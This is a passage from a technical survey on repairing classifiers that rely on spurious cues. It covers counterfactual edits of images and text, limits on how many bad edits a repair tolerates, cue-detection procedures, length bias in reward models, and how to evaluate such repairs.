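Before any edits, the core feature and cue B together outweigh a reversed cue A. Editing only B removes its contribution, so the model misclassifies the group with A reversed, which it had previously classified correctly. Editing only A lets the model classify every group correctly, because the core feature outweighs B.

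This mistake is easy to make because editing only B gives 95% accuracy on ordinary held-out data, while editing only A gives 90% (last column). With only B edited, the classifier follows A. If A agreed with the label only 10% of the time in deployment and B agreed as often as before, accuracy would be 79% with no edits, 10% after editing B and 90% after editing A.

Two general results follow from the formula:

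- **Worst-group accuracy never falls as coverage grows.** The lowest score belongs to examples on which every uncovered cue is reversed, and it equals s_core minus the strengths of all those cues. Covering another cue removes one of the subtracted terms, so the lowest score rises. Accuracy may still stay at zero, as it does in the example after editing only B.
- **A single group can get worse.** Covering a cue lowers the score of every group in which that cue agreed with the label, by exactly the cue's strength s. A group goes from right to wrong when its score was above zero but no greater than s. In the example, the group with A reversed had a score of 0.99, and covering B subtracts 1.73.

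In this model, editing B removes the counterweight to A but does not strengthen A, whose weight stays at 2.94. A's weight can grow when the cues overlap. If B were an exact copy of A, logistic regression with the smallest possible weights would give each a weight of 1.47, and editing B would raise A's weight to 2.94. Alavi's proofs exclude this case by assuming independence. The cues in UrbanCars and in Alavi's own image experiments are also independent within each class, so there is little evidence on how well the rule works for correlated cues.

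The rule also implies that edits need not cover every cue. The model classifies all groups correctly once the core feature outweighs the uncovered cues combined, and covering the strongest cues first achieves this with the fewest edits. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about order from experiments with backgrounds and watermarks. Their networks relied more on backgrounds than on watermarks, and performance with both cues fell between the results with either alone. They infer that removing a cue without knowing which cues are strong may increase reliance on a strong one.

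A large number of weak cues is harder to handle. Suppose there are 20 cues that each agree with the label 60% of the time, so each has a strength of 0.41. A core feature that is 90% reliable outweighs only five of them, so edits would have to cover the other 15. Even a 99% reliable core feature outweighs only 11. But this standard is demanding, because it requires the right answer even when all the unedited cues point to the wrong label at once, which may rarely happen in deployment.

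Alavi proves the same additive rule for a training set in which the core feature and the uncovered cues always agree with the label. On such data, gradient descent moves towards the maximum-margin solution, and a feature's strength is its squared magnitude rather than its log-odds. A large or vivid cue is therefore strong even if it is no more reliable than the core feature.

### Tests on deep networks

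Alavi tested the rule on photographs of cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Four artificial cues (a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern of stripes) each matched the label in 95% of the training images. Alavi trained networks with each of the 16 possible sets of covered cues and tested them on all 16 combinations of agreeing and reversed cues.

Ordinary training reached 99.2% accuracy on data like the training set and 0.0% on the worst group. A model using only the animal could reach about 73% accuracy, which corresponds to a strength of roughly 1.0, compared with 2.94 for each cue. The rule therefore predicts that the model can be right on every group only if all four cues are covered. Average worst-group accuracy was 0.1% with one cue covered, 0.7% with two, 6.3% with three and 70.9% with all four, so stopping after three edits would have given little of the benefit. Covering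 all four also lowered accuracy on data like the training set to 73.0%.

Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points in groups where the edited cue had agreed with the label and an unedited cue was reversed. Across all groups and edits, 72.5% of the changes in accuracy were statistically significant, and 97.6% of those were in the predicted direction.

A second experiment used photographs of birds with two cues, a background that matched the label 95% of the time and a watermark that matched it 90% of the time. The network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Its accuracies were:

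| Edited cues | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | 99.5% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | 99.5% | 85.8% |
| Both | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.3% |

Each single edit helped the worst group far more than it hurt the group with the other cue reversed. Partial coverage is useful here because the birds are much easier to recognize than the small pictures of cats and dogs. When an edit covered one cue, the network became more sensitive to the other, so in this case it did come to rely more on the remaining cue.

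Alavi then added four more cues to the cat and dog images and covered only the original four. Average accuracy over the 15 groups in which only uncovered cues were reversed fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven of these groups got worse and none improved. In the other four, only one cue was reversed, and the remaining three uncovered cues outweighed it. The network probably came close to ignoring the animal and following the majority of the four uncovered cues, which would give an average of about 47% if it were right in half of the ties.

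As in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments, testing only for the targeted cues would have missed this failure. Accuracy was 99.2% on data like the training set and 100.0% in groups where only the targeted cues were reversed.

Alavi also reran the UrbanCars benchmark. *Just Train Twice* reduced the background loss from 8.3 to 1.2 points but increased the object loss from 10.1 to 16.4. Exact edits of both cues left losses of at most 2.1 points and raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. Refitting the last layer on group-balanced data gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.9%.

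### Where the predictions failed

According to the rule, editing a cue that agrees with the label should not affect a group whose reversed cues have all been edited already. On the cat and dog images, such groups lost 8.5 points on average. Most of the loss came from editing the last remaining cue, which led to an average drop of 24.5 points, compared with 1.8 for earlier edits. The rule assumes that the core feature points to the correct label, but many of these animals are hard to recognize. The cues had indicated the correct label on those images, and the last edit removed that information.

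The rule also failed on the bird photographs when Alavi used average strengths. The core feature had a measured strength of about 4.7 and the two cues together about 3.5, so the rule predicted that no group would go from right to wrong. The accuracies changed anyway because some birds are much harder to recognize than the average one. A version that measured each cue's effect on each image worked far better, explaining 99.6% of the variation in accuracy across groups of cat and dog images with several reversed cues. The additive structure therefore seems sound for these networks, but a single average strength for the core feature can be misleading.

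Worst-group accuracy also departed slightly from the theory. It fell significantly in two of the 32 steps that added a cue to the coverage, but by less than one point and from a level near zero.

Leaving some images unedited is a more practical problem. If edits reach only half of the examples, a cue that was 95% reliable still agrees with the label 72.5% of the time and has a strength of about 0.97. On the cat and dog images with all four cues covered, editing each image with probability one half lowered worst-group accuracy from 70.9% to 40.3%. It made little difference on the bird photographs. Alavi recommends editing every training example, which is safer when the core feature is weak.

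### Finding cues by trial edits

Edits can also show which cues a trained model uses. Alavi's procedure, called PEEL, needs no cue labels:

1. Someone proposes a list of edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark, along with some *null edits* that should not matter, such as a small crop.
2. The procedure applies each edit to held-out images and measures the average change in the model's score, whichever direction the change takes.
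3. It keeps the edits that change the score significantly more than the strongest null edit does, after a check on a sample that they leave the core feature intact.
4. It retrains the model on images with all of these cues randomized, then repeats the test until no new edit passes.

In the linear model, reversing a cue of strength s changes the score by 2s. A random edit reverses the cue half the time, so the average change is s. The test therefore ranks cues by strength, and covering them in that order takes the fewest edits. In the earlier example, A would rank above B.

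A simpler test counts how often an edit changes the predicted label. This test can stop earlier. In the example, once A is covered, reversing B never changes a prediction, so no further edit is needed. But the test can miss redundant cues. Suppose the core feature has a strength of 1, two cues have strengths of 0.8 each, and all three always agree in the available images. The score is 2.6. Reversing either cue lowers it to 1.0, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so the test detects neither cue. If both cues are reversed in deployment, the score is −0.6 and the model is wrong. A test that measures the change in score would detect both cues, because reversing either one changes the score by 1.6.

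In the images with eight cues, one cue can decide a prediction only when the other seven split four to three, assuming the cues are equally strong and the weak core feature is ignored. With 95% reliable cues, that happens in about 0.4% of images. The test that counted changed predictions found no cues in three of five runs. The test based on scores found all eight in every run, and the retrained networks reached 71.2% worst-group accuracy.

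Repeating the test after retraining also matters, because a single round can miss a cue that the model starts to use only after the others are edited. In one run with four cues, the network hardly used the stripes at first, and editing them changed its score by only 0.08. After the other three cues had been edited, editing the stripes changed the score by 2.97.

The choice of null edits can also affect the result. In one version of the procedure, Alavi used slight blurring and brightness changes as the null edits. To check this version, Alavi tested 30 harmless edits, which replaced a background or object with another of the same type, such as one land scene with another, or moved a watermark without removing it. Ten were wrongly flagged as revealing a cue, because any large change to an image can move the score. When Alavi used harmless edits of this kind as the null edits instead, none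 were flagged, and the real cues still were. Alavi made this correction after the main results, so it is less convincing than a test planned in advance.

All of this depends on someone proposing the right edit. Alavi automated this step by comparing images that were difficult for the model with those it classified most confidently. On Waterbirds, 93% of the difficult landbirds had a water background, while none of the confidently classified ones did. A vision-language model described the images, and a language model turned the differences into hypotheses. This process identified the background on Waterbirds and both cues on UrbanCars.

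In text, the same approach never proposed the main cue, which is word overlap between two sentences. Models trained on MultiNLI often treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other, and the HANS challenge set tests for this. In every run, the procedure instead confirmed mostly features of style and complexity. Alavi attributes the failure to the procedure's use of word counts for single sentences, which cannot represent a relation between two sentences.

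Choosing edits was unnecessary in this case, since training on all 12 available kinds of rewriting raised accuracy on HANS from 59.0% to 64.7%, while training on only the edits that the procedure selected raised it to 62.8%. A product of experts whose bias model received the known overlap features reached 69.8%. When another method added the rewrites one kind at a time, accuracy fell to 56.6% after the first kind and rose to 62.3% only as the method added more.

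## Edits that miss the cue or change the core feature

Alavi could make exact edits because the images were built from separate parts, such as a bird and a background. With ordinary images and text, a person or a generative model has to make the edit. The edit may leave the cue in place, so the cue still predicts the label. Or it may change the core feature while the example keeps its old label, for example by turning a duck into a sparrow while replacing the forest behind it.

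A *validator*, usually another model, checks the edits and discards the bad ones. A *false accept* is an edit that passes this check even though it changed the core feature and kept the old label.

### How many false accepts a repair can tolerate

The linear model from the previous section gives an exact limit. Let p be the share of examples in which the core feature agrees with the label, and δ the share of accepted edits that are false accepts. A false accept reverses the core feature, so after editing it agrees with the label in a share

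p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ = p − δ(2p − 1)

of the examples. The cues that no edit covers are as reliable as before. Let R be the sum of their log-odds, and σ(R) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴿ) the probability with those log-odds. The core feature outweighs these cues only if its agreement with the label is above σ(R), so δ must stay below

δ* = (p − σ(R)) / (2p − 1).

In the earlier example, the core feature was 90% reliable, cue A 95% and cue B 85%. Once edits cover A, only B is left, so σ(R) is 0.85 and δ* is 0.05/0.80, or 6.25%. With more false accepts than that, the classifier follows B again and fails whenever B is reversed. If edits cover both cues, R is zero, σ(R) is 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. The limits for other cases are:

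| Uncovered cue | Core feature 90% reliable | Core feature 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 75% reliable | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| 85% reliable | 6.3% | 14.3% |
| 95% reliable | Fails without any bad edits | 4.1% |

Inaccurate edits can therefore be worth adding if they cover another cue. Suppose the edits of cue A produce 8% false accepts, which is too many while cue B is uncovered. Adding edits of B that bring the total to 15% would still repair the worst group, because the limit on false accepts would rise to 50% once both cues were covered.

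### When one bad edit is enough

The tolerance can disappear if the training data are noiseless, meaning that the core feature and every uncovered cue always agree with the label. A genuine example then has margin w_core + w_cue, where each w is a feature's contribution to the score. A false accept has margin w_cue − w_core, because its core feature disagrees with its label. The smallest margin is largest when the core weight is zero, as in Nagarajan and colleagues' four-point example but with the core feature and the cue exchanged.

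In Alavi's simulation, one false accept among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 steps of gradient descent, as soon as the model had fitted that example. However, a single genuine example whose uncovered cue disagrees with the label is enough to give the core feature some weight again. Penalizing large weights also restores some tolerance of false accepts, because it reduces the pressure to fit every example.

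### False accepts in trained networks

To test the theory on photographs, Alavi used the bird images with two cues, a background and a watermark. In the false accepts, a bird of the other type replaced the original but the label stayed the same. With only the background covered, making 5% of the edits false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. Training until the network fitted every example lowered it to 47.2%.

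The formula had predicted a limit of 10% for this case and 50% with both cues covered. Both were too high because only 21% of the images showed the rarer type of bird. A classifier starts out biased towards the common class, so the core feature has to outweigh that bias as well as the uncovered cue. Including the class imbalance lowers the limits to 3% and 21%, close to where accuracy collapsed. Alavi derived this correction after the first predictions failed, so the close match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

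Part of the loss in accuracy came from a training term that rewards the network for making the same prediction before and after an edit. When an edit that changes the bird is wrongly accepted, this term trains the network to make the same prediction for two different birds. At 10% false accepts, worst-group accuracy was 85.9% with the term and 96.9% without it.

The pictures of cats and dogs showed no sharp threshold. With all four cues covered, worst-group accuracy fell gradually from 73.3% to 54.7% as the share of false accepts rose to 30%, although the linear model predicts no change in this range. The pictures probably vary too much in difficulty for one threshold to apply to all of them.

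Checking a small sample by hand catches the worst types of edit. When the automated procedure skipped this check, it accepted the swapped birds as a valid type of edit, and worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. With the check, all 50 swaps examined were bad, so the procedure rejected that type. But a sample of 50 is too small to confirm a low error rate. Even with no bad edits in the sample, the true rate could be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence, above the 3% limit for partial coverage. Ruling out a rate above 3% would take about 100 examples with no bad ones.

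### Generated edits that leave the cue in place

Alavi also tested edits from a generative model that repaints part of an image according to a text instruction. A vision-language model served as the validator. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Generated edits | Exact edits | Best method with cue labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with two cues | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% | 89.6% |
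| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% | 86.9% |
| Spawrious, one background per class | 55.1% | 73.2% | Not available | 80.1% |
| Spawrious, several backgrounds per class | 34.1% | 46.5% | Not available | 44.1% |
| CelebA hair colour | 44.8% | 42.8% | Not available | 89.9% |

Only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the true background. False accepts were a smaller problem. Where the true outline of the object was known, at most 0.3% of the edits damaged the object.

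Suppose a background agrees with the label in 95% of images, and an editor tries to switch the background in a copy of each image, which is then added to the data. If every edit worked, the background would agree with the label in 50% of the combined data. If 43% of the edits worked, it would agree in 76%, and if 14% worked, in 89%. In the linear model, a core feature that agrees with the label 85% of the time would outweigh the background in the 76% case but not in the 89% case.

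On CelebA, the method did no better than ordinary training. The cue is gender, which affects much of the face, so an editor can hardly change it without altering other features. In one of three runs, the final check rejected the direct gender edit and kept only a beard edit and an irrelevant edit. The other two runs kept no edits. Part of the small drop may also come from the retraining procedure, which used a subset of the images and scored 43.5% without edits.

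Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. Many fast editors move an image straight across a classifier's decision boundary, which can change hair colour, makeup and gender together. Their own editor moves the image's internal representation along one direction at a time, such as gender, and then turns the result back into an image. A teacher discards edits that changed the core feature, and the classifier trains on the rest. This method repaired classifiers better than GroupDRO and other methods that use cue labels.

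However, the directions for CelebA came from annotated attributes, and in most tests the teacher was a classifier trained on unbiased data. Neither is normally available when the cue is unknown. In a much less laborious version, a person judges each direction once from a collage of edited images, but this can miss a direction that damages the core feature in only a few images. The automatic names of directions can also be misleading. One direction named "bin" changed the body of a railway car, which was the core feature.

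Automatic validators can also accept far too many bad edits. In another of Alavi's tests, a network trained to propose edits often painted over the object itself. CLIP, the image–text model used as the validator, accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

### Rewriting text to change its label

Someone who cannot isolate the cue can edit the core feature instead and change the label to match. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. The researchers rejected about 2% of the revised reviews. They also had workers revise sentence pairs from SNLI, had other workers check the labels, and discarded about 9% of the data.

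The two versions of a review normally share their genre, length and most of their words. Each of these features therefore occurs equally often with both labels, including cues that nobody has identified. The editors only need to recognize what makes a review positive or negative. A small recurrent network trained on the reviews had these accuracies:

| Training reviews | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
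|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

The combined set was twice as large, which probably explains some of the gain. The revised test reviews came from the same editing process as the revised training reviews, so they are a weak test of how the model would handle other changes. The language model BERT lost less accuracy on revised reviews, but its accuracy on the sentence pairs fell by more than 30 points when the first sentence had been revised.

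A worker can usually reverse a label in several ways and needs only one. When two workers revised the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. Core features that a worker leaves unchanged then occur with both labels, as the spurious cues do.

Joshi and He (2021) showed in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that training on counterfactual edits can teach a model to ignore real evidence. In their example, a caption mentions two children eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in a second sentence makes that sentence contradict the caption. A model trained on such pairs can learn to compare only the verbs, and then miss the contradiction when "two" becomes "three".

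They grouped the SNLI edits by type and trained the language model RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. These are its accuracies on different types of test edits:

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Numbers changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited examples | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
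| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on insertions helped the model with other insertions but lowered its accuracy on negation by 14 points. Replacing phrases did less harm, probably because this type includes many different changes. Joshi and He also proved, for a simple linear model, that editing too few of the core features gives a larger error than using no edited data. (The paper puts the threshold at about 77% of the squared core signal, but its stated definitions appear to give 50%.)

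Edits do not always cause this damage. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about short passages, training on edits that replaced words raised accuracy on every type of test edit, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on edits that changed numbers. Using more types of edits with the same training set size also improved accuracy on a different set of sentence pairs.

Human edits can also strengthen existing cues. If workers often create a contradiction by inserting "not", the word becomes an even better predictor of contradictions. Joshi and He found that the edited sentence pairs worsened two well-known biases, towards negation words and word overlap. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) found that adding edited examples had no advantage over adding a similar number of ordinary ones, and sometimes made models less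 robust to difficult test cases.

One answer is to make the edits more varied. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model make more than the smallest possible changes to film reviews. In some settings, training on these reviews worked better than training on the human edits.

Another approach, *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (Plyler and Chi, 2025), improves the editor over several rounds. It trains a model to select the passage that best predicts the label, rewrites that passage for the opposite label, and trains a new selector on the original and edited texts. In a beer review labelled for smell, the selector might wrongly pick "It tastes fantastic", and changing this to "It tastes terrible" would leave the praise for the smell under a negative label. The core feature would then contradict the label, as it does after a false accept.

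Their analysis also gives a limit for the first selector's error rate, but the effect of this limit grows with each round. Later selectors converge on the core feature if the first selector's error rate is below the limit, and on the cue if it is above. In a simulation where the core feature matched the label 90% of the time and the cue 85%, a first selector with a 27% error rate still led to convergence on the core feature. The method beat its baselines on all eight datasets tested, but it assumes that the core feature predicts the label better than the cue does, which is false for many of the strong cues that debiasing is meant to remove.

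### Changing the object instead of the background

Image editing can use the same strategy. *DDB* (Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar) locates the bird in a Waterbirds image, repaints it as the other type and changes the label. The background is unchanged, so a landbird on land becomes a waterbird on land.

This is particularly useful for CelebA, because hair is easier to isolate than gender. Their method repaints the hair and leaves the rest of the face alone. Worst-group accuracy rose from 42.2% to 85.8%, while Alavi's attempt to edit gender gave no improvement. The hair-editing method also reached 93.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training, and 81.2% on MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with different surroundings, compared with 67.0%. The researchers tuned these results on validation data with group labels, so the method used some knowledge of the cue.

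An edit that fails to change the object now produces a mislabelled image. Yazdan Parast and colleagues use the original classifier to filter out such images. They keep an image only if the classifier's confidence in the old label falls and the repainted area contributes enough to the new label. Skipping these checks lowered worst-group accuracy by 4.1 points on CelebA and 1.7 on Waterbirds. The loss on MetaShift was only 0.6 points, even though the checks had rejected 433 of 800 images, so many of the rejected images were probably harmless.

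These checks have a weakness because they use the original classifier, which relies on the cue. If it still classifies a correctly painted waterbird in a forest as a landbird, the method discards the image, even though the training set needs such examples.

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park et al., 2026) combines both strategies. A vision-language model lists keywords for every image, and the method picks the keyword most informative about each class, excluding the class name. For the two types of bird, it picked "water" and "forest". A text-guided editor then changes the cue in one copy of each image and the object in another.

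They tested this on training sets in which the cue always agreed with the label, so there were no cue-conflicting images to upweight. On Waterbirds, accuracy on cue-conflicting test images rose from 21.7% to 58.3%, while accuracy on cue-aligned images fell from 95.1% to 91.5%. They also compared editing with generating new images from a written description. The figures are averages of the accuracies on cue-aligned and cue-conflicting images:

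| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adding generated images | Adding edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 50.3% | 69.1% | 94.0% |
| Faces, age with gender as the cue | 68.6% | 62.0% | 80.7% |
| Cats and dogs, fur brightness as the cue | 58.7% | 61.8% | 78.0% |
| Waterbirds | 58.4% | 62.0% | 74.9% |

Editing did best on all four datasets, and generating new faces was worse than doing nothing. A description leaves out details such as pose and camera angle, so an image generated from it can differ from the originals in many unintended ways. On Waterbirds, changing only the birds gave 72.0% and changing only the backgrounds gave 66.9%. This fits Alavi's finding that editors often leave the background in place, although the two studies used different editors.

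The results on fully biased data are consistent with the earlier point that such data cannot identify the core feature, because Seo and colleagues brought in outside knowledge. They excluded keywords that name the class and used an editor already trained on other images.

Edited images may help little when the image editor is trained on the same biased data as the classifier. In *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026) trained classifiers to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. They selected the training images so that sex predicted the disease, then trained their image generators on the same images. With full labels and a cue that was right 95% of the time, the best edited images raised the AUC from 81.8% to 84.3%. When the cue was always right, the AUC rose only from 50.3% to 52.7%. In that case, the training data included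 no men with the disease and no women without it, so the generators could not learn which differences came from the disease and which from sex.

The study also compared three assumptions about what else should change when an attribute is edited. Averaged over all levels of bias and labelling, edits raised the AUC from 78.9% to 79.8% when they changed only the chosen attribute, to 81.5% when they also changed everything statistically associated with it, and to 81.7% when they followed a causal graph in which age affects the disease but not the reverse.

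When the version based on associations removed the disease from an X-ray, it also tended to make the patient look younger, because healthy patients in the data were younger on average. This strengthened age as a cue while the researchers were trying to remove sex as one. The causal version avoids this only if its graph is right. In a test with digits, reversing the graph's arrows made the causal version about as bad on each edit as the worse of the other two versions.

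### Better answers that are also longer

Developers train chatbots to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which one is labelled as better. Length and formatting are common spurious cues, but they can be entangled with quality. For example, adding a missing explanation makes an answer both clearer and longer.

An editor that improves an answer changes the core feature correctly but also changes the cue. If most of the improved answers are longer, the edited pairs teach the reward model to prefer longer answers. Keeping the length fixed could require removing useful content, and paraphrasing an answer to vary its style can accidentally change its meaning.

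Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, avoid having to separate the two in the text. Their method, Crome, works as follows:

1. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy.
2. It rewrites answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, and the pair gets a label for which version is better.
3. The method attaches the same pairs, and the original ones, to an unrelated question and labels them as ties.
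4. The reward model trains on all of these pairs, with a loss that pushes the two scores together whenever the label is a tie.

Neither answer addresses the unrelated question, so the longer and clearer one should no longer win. The tie also covers unlisted differences in style. The table gives accuracies for models built on Gemma-2-9B on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models prefer the better answer. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs to reduce spurious preferences.

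| Method | Average | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.2% | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning. On the hard chat questions, Crome was only slightly ahead of RRM, and it was behind (65.8% against 69.2%) with a reward model that scores each answer separately. Crome was also more accurate than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of rewritten input, for example those with paraphrases or irrelevant text. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% compared with the normal test, and RRM's by 21.5%, so much of Crome's lead on rewritten inputs came from already being more accurate on the normal test.

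Crome's theory does not cover the entangled case, because its main theorem assumes that changing a real quality has no effect on the spurious features. In practice, making an answer clearer often makes it longer. The ties are meant to handle this, but a flexible model could learn to ignore length for unrelated questions and still reward it for relevant ones. The experiments suggest that some of what the model learns from the ties carries over to relevant questions, but they do not show how much of the preference for length remains.

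Crome's data filter could also concentrate bad edits, because it keeps the edited pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong. If 5% of the pairs had the wrong label, and the filter kept 90% of those but only 30% of the correctly labeled ones, about 14% of the remaining edited pairs would have the wrong label.

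## Checking the repair and choosing another remedy

The usual evidence that a repair worked is higher worst-group accuracy. But that score covers only the cues labelled in the test data, so a model can score well and still rely on an unlabelled cue. Even when the cues are labelled, the score can mislead, depending on which groups the practitioner tests and how they chose the method's settings.

### Testing every combination of reversed cues

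Alavi's bird photographs have two cues, a background and a watermark. These are average accuracies over three runs:

| Training | Neither reversed | Background reversed | Watermark reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.6% | 91.7% | 97.3% | 65.9% |
| Random edits | 99.6% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 76.9% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 97.7% | 96.7% | 86.6% | 82.2% |
| Exact edits of both cues | 98.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.0% |

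The random edits came from a library that also contained harmless and damaging ones. Someone who tested that model by reversing one cue at a time would see about 97% in both tests and miss the 20-point drop from reversing both together.

Alavi also replaced the bird with one of the other type and counted how often the prediction matched the new bird. The rate was 58.8% after ordinary training, 97.0% after exact edits and 45.8% after random edits. The random edits raised worst-group accuracy but made the model less responsive to a change of bird, probably because some of them swapped the bird and kept the old label.

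With k two-valued cues there are 2ᵏ combinations, so eight cues give 256, and the rarest hardly occur in natural data. If the cues can be edited exactly, every test image can appear in every combination, which avoids this problem. Otherwise the size of each group matters, because an accuracy of 80% measured on 50 images has a margin of error of about 11 points.

A test set with a reversed cue may also be harder for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on two sets of sentence pairs in which the sentences share most of their words but one does not follow from the other. RoBERTa scored 93.6% on pairs from MultiNLI but 56.2% on HANS, whose pairs often depend on passive constructions or words such as "probably". Part of the low HANS score therefore comes from unfamiliar grammar, not reliance on word overlap.

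### Hidden use of group labels

Many methods that train without group labels, including *Just Train Twice*, still use them to choose settings. *Just Train Twice* reached 49.8% worst-group accuracy on CelebA in Alavi's comparison, which did not tune its hyperparameters, and 81.1% in the tuned results quoted earlier. Alavi still used group-labelled validation data to select the model that scored 49.8%. Last-layer retraining usually depends on group labels more directly, because it fits the new layer to group-balanced validation data.

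The composition of a validation set can also supply group information. ShortcutProbe, another method in the comparison, retrains the last layer on held-out images labeled only by class. It raised worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 20.0% to 88.5%, but the UrbanCars validation set contains every combination of car, background and object equally often. On Spawrious, a collection of synthetic dog images, the validation images resembled the training images and the method brought no improvement. It helped on CelebA, whose validation set is not balanced, so composition does not explain all of its success.

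Anyone who reports a repair should state which labels they used for tuning and what the validation set contained. They should also run the whole procedure on data they believe to be unbiased, because methods such as *Learning from Failure* can lower accuracy when there is no bias to remove.

### When a probe can still read the cue

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a cue from a model's internal representation. If the probe succeeds after a repair, that does not show that the repair failed. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that successful repairs often make the cue easier for a probe to predict.

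They trained BERT on MultiNLI with and without a bias model, froze each network, and fitted a linear probe to predict whether the second sentence contains only words from the first. Their main measure was compression, the number of bits needed to transmit the cue's values by guessing, divided by the number needed when using the representation. A value of 1 means the representation does not help. One debiasing method, debiased focal loss, multiplies each example's loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the bias model's probability for the correct label.

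| Network | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy where overlap misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | Not tested |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | Not tested |
| Ordinary training | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 92.0% | 73.1% |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

The debiased models were right almost twice as often when word overlap was misleading, but the probe extracted the overlap from them more easily. Raising γ from 1 to 4, which strengthens the debiasing, also made the overlap easier to extract.

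The pattern is common but not universal. Robustness and compression were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and cue, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.76. In the seventh, the correlation was −0.26. Each correlation is based on only six to eight models. On another dataset, SNLI, two debiased models had lower compression for word overlap than the ordinary model but were more robust.

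Joshi and colleagues offer an explanation based on their distinction between irrelevant and necessary features. A model that understands "not good" has to represent "not" in some form, so a probe can find it. They tested this with sequences of ten integers. In one task, the label depended on whether the first two numbers matched, and it didn't matter whether the sequence contained a 2. In the other, a 2 reversed the label. As they weakened the correlation between the 2 and the label, the irrelevant 2 became harder to read from the network, but the necessary 2 stayed easy to read even when it was statistically independent of the label.

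A probe can still read an irrelevant cue after debiasing. When Joshi and colleagues balanced MultiNLI on added punctuation, compression fell greatly, but the probe was still 97.7% accurate. Their two bias-model methods left compression at 42.9 and 48.5, close to the 47.6 of ordinary training. Their conclusion that debiasing makes irrelevant cues harder to read is therefore clearly true only for balancing.

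A low probe score can mislead too. In the CelebA experiments described below, gender was hardest to predict from the representation of the model with the lowest worst-group accuracy. Probes measure what information is available in a representation, not whether the model uses it, which can be tested by changing the input and checking how the prediction responds.

### Choosing a placebo for a trial edit

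A trial edit changes the cue directly, but it needs a suitable control. As described earlier, 10 of Alavi's 30 harmless edits were mistaken for cues when the controls were slight blurring and brightness changes. None were when the controls were *placebos*, which make the same kind of change as the real edit but keep the cue's value.

The weak controls failed because the procedure edits the images on which the model is most and least confident. Almost any large change tends to lower the high scores and raise the low ones. A slight change in brightness is too small to have this effect, but a new background has it even when the type of scene stays the same.

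To measure the problem, Alavi ran the test with a second placebo in place of the real edit. With blur and brightness controls, 14 of 64 such tests wrongly detected a cue. With placebo controls, none did, and all 34 tests of real cues on the original models still passed.

Good controls matter most after a repair. Alavi retested cues that the training data had already randomized. With weak controls, 9 of 28 retests still flagged a cue, although the edits had changed the models' scores by only about as much as a placebo does. With placebo controls, none of the retests flagged a cue. A practitioner relying on the weak controls might have concluded that the repair had failed and started another round.

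### An audited bound on the error

Alavi also derives an upper bound on a repaired model's error rate on edited images. If the model misclassifies a valid edit, either it also misclassifies the original image or the edit changed its prediction. The error rate on valid edits is therefore at most the error rate on the originals plus the rate at which valid edits change the prediction.

The second rate is hard to measure because a validator lets some false accepts through. If they make up at most a share δ of the accepted edits, the rate among valid edits is at most the rate among all accepted edits divided by 1 − δ. With allowances for sampling error, the bound is

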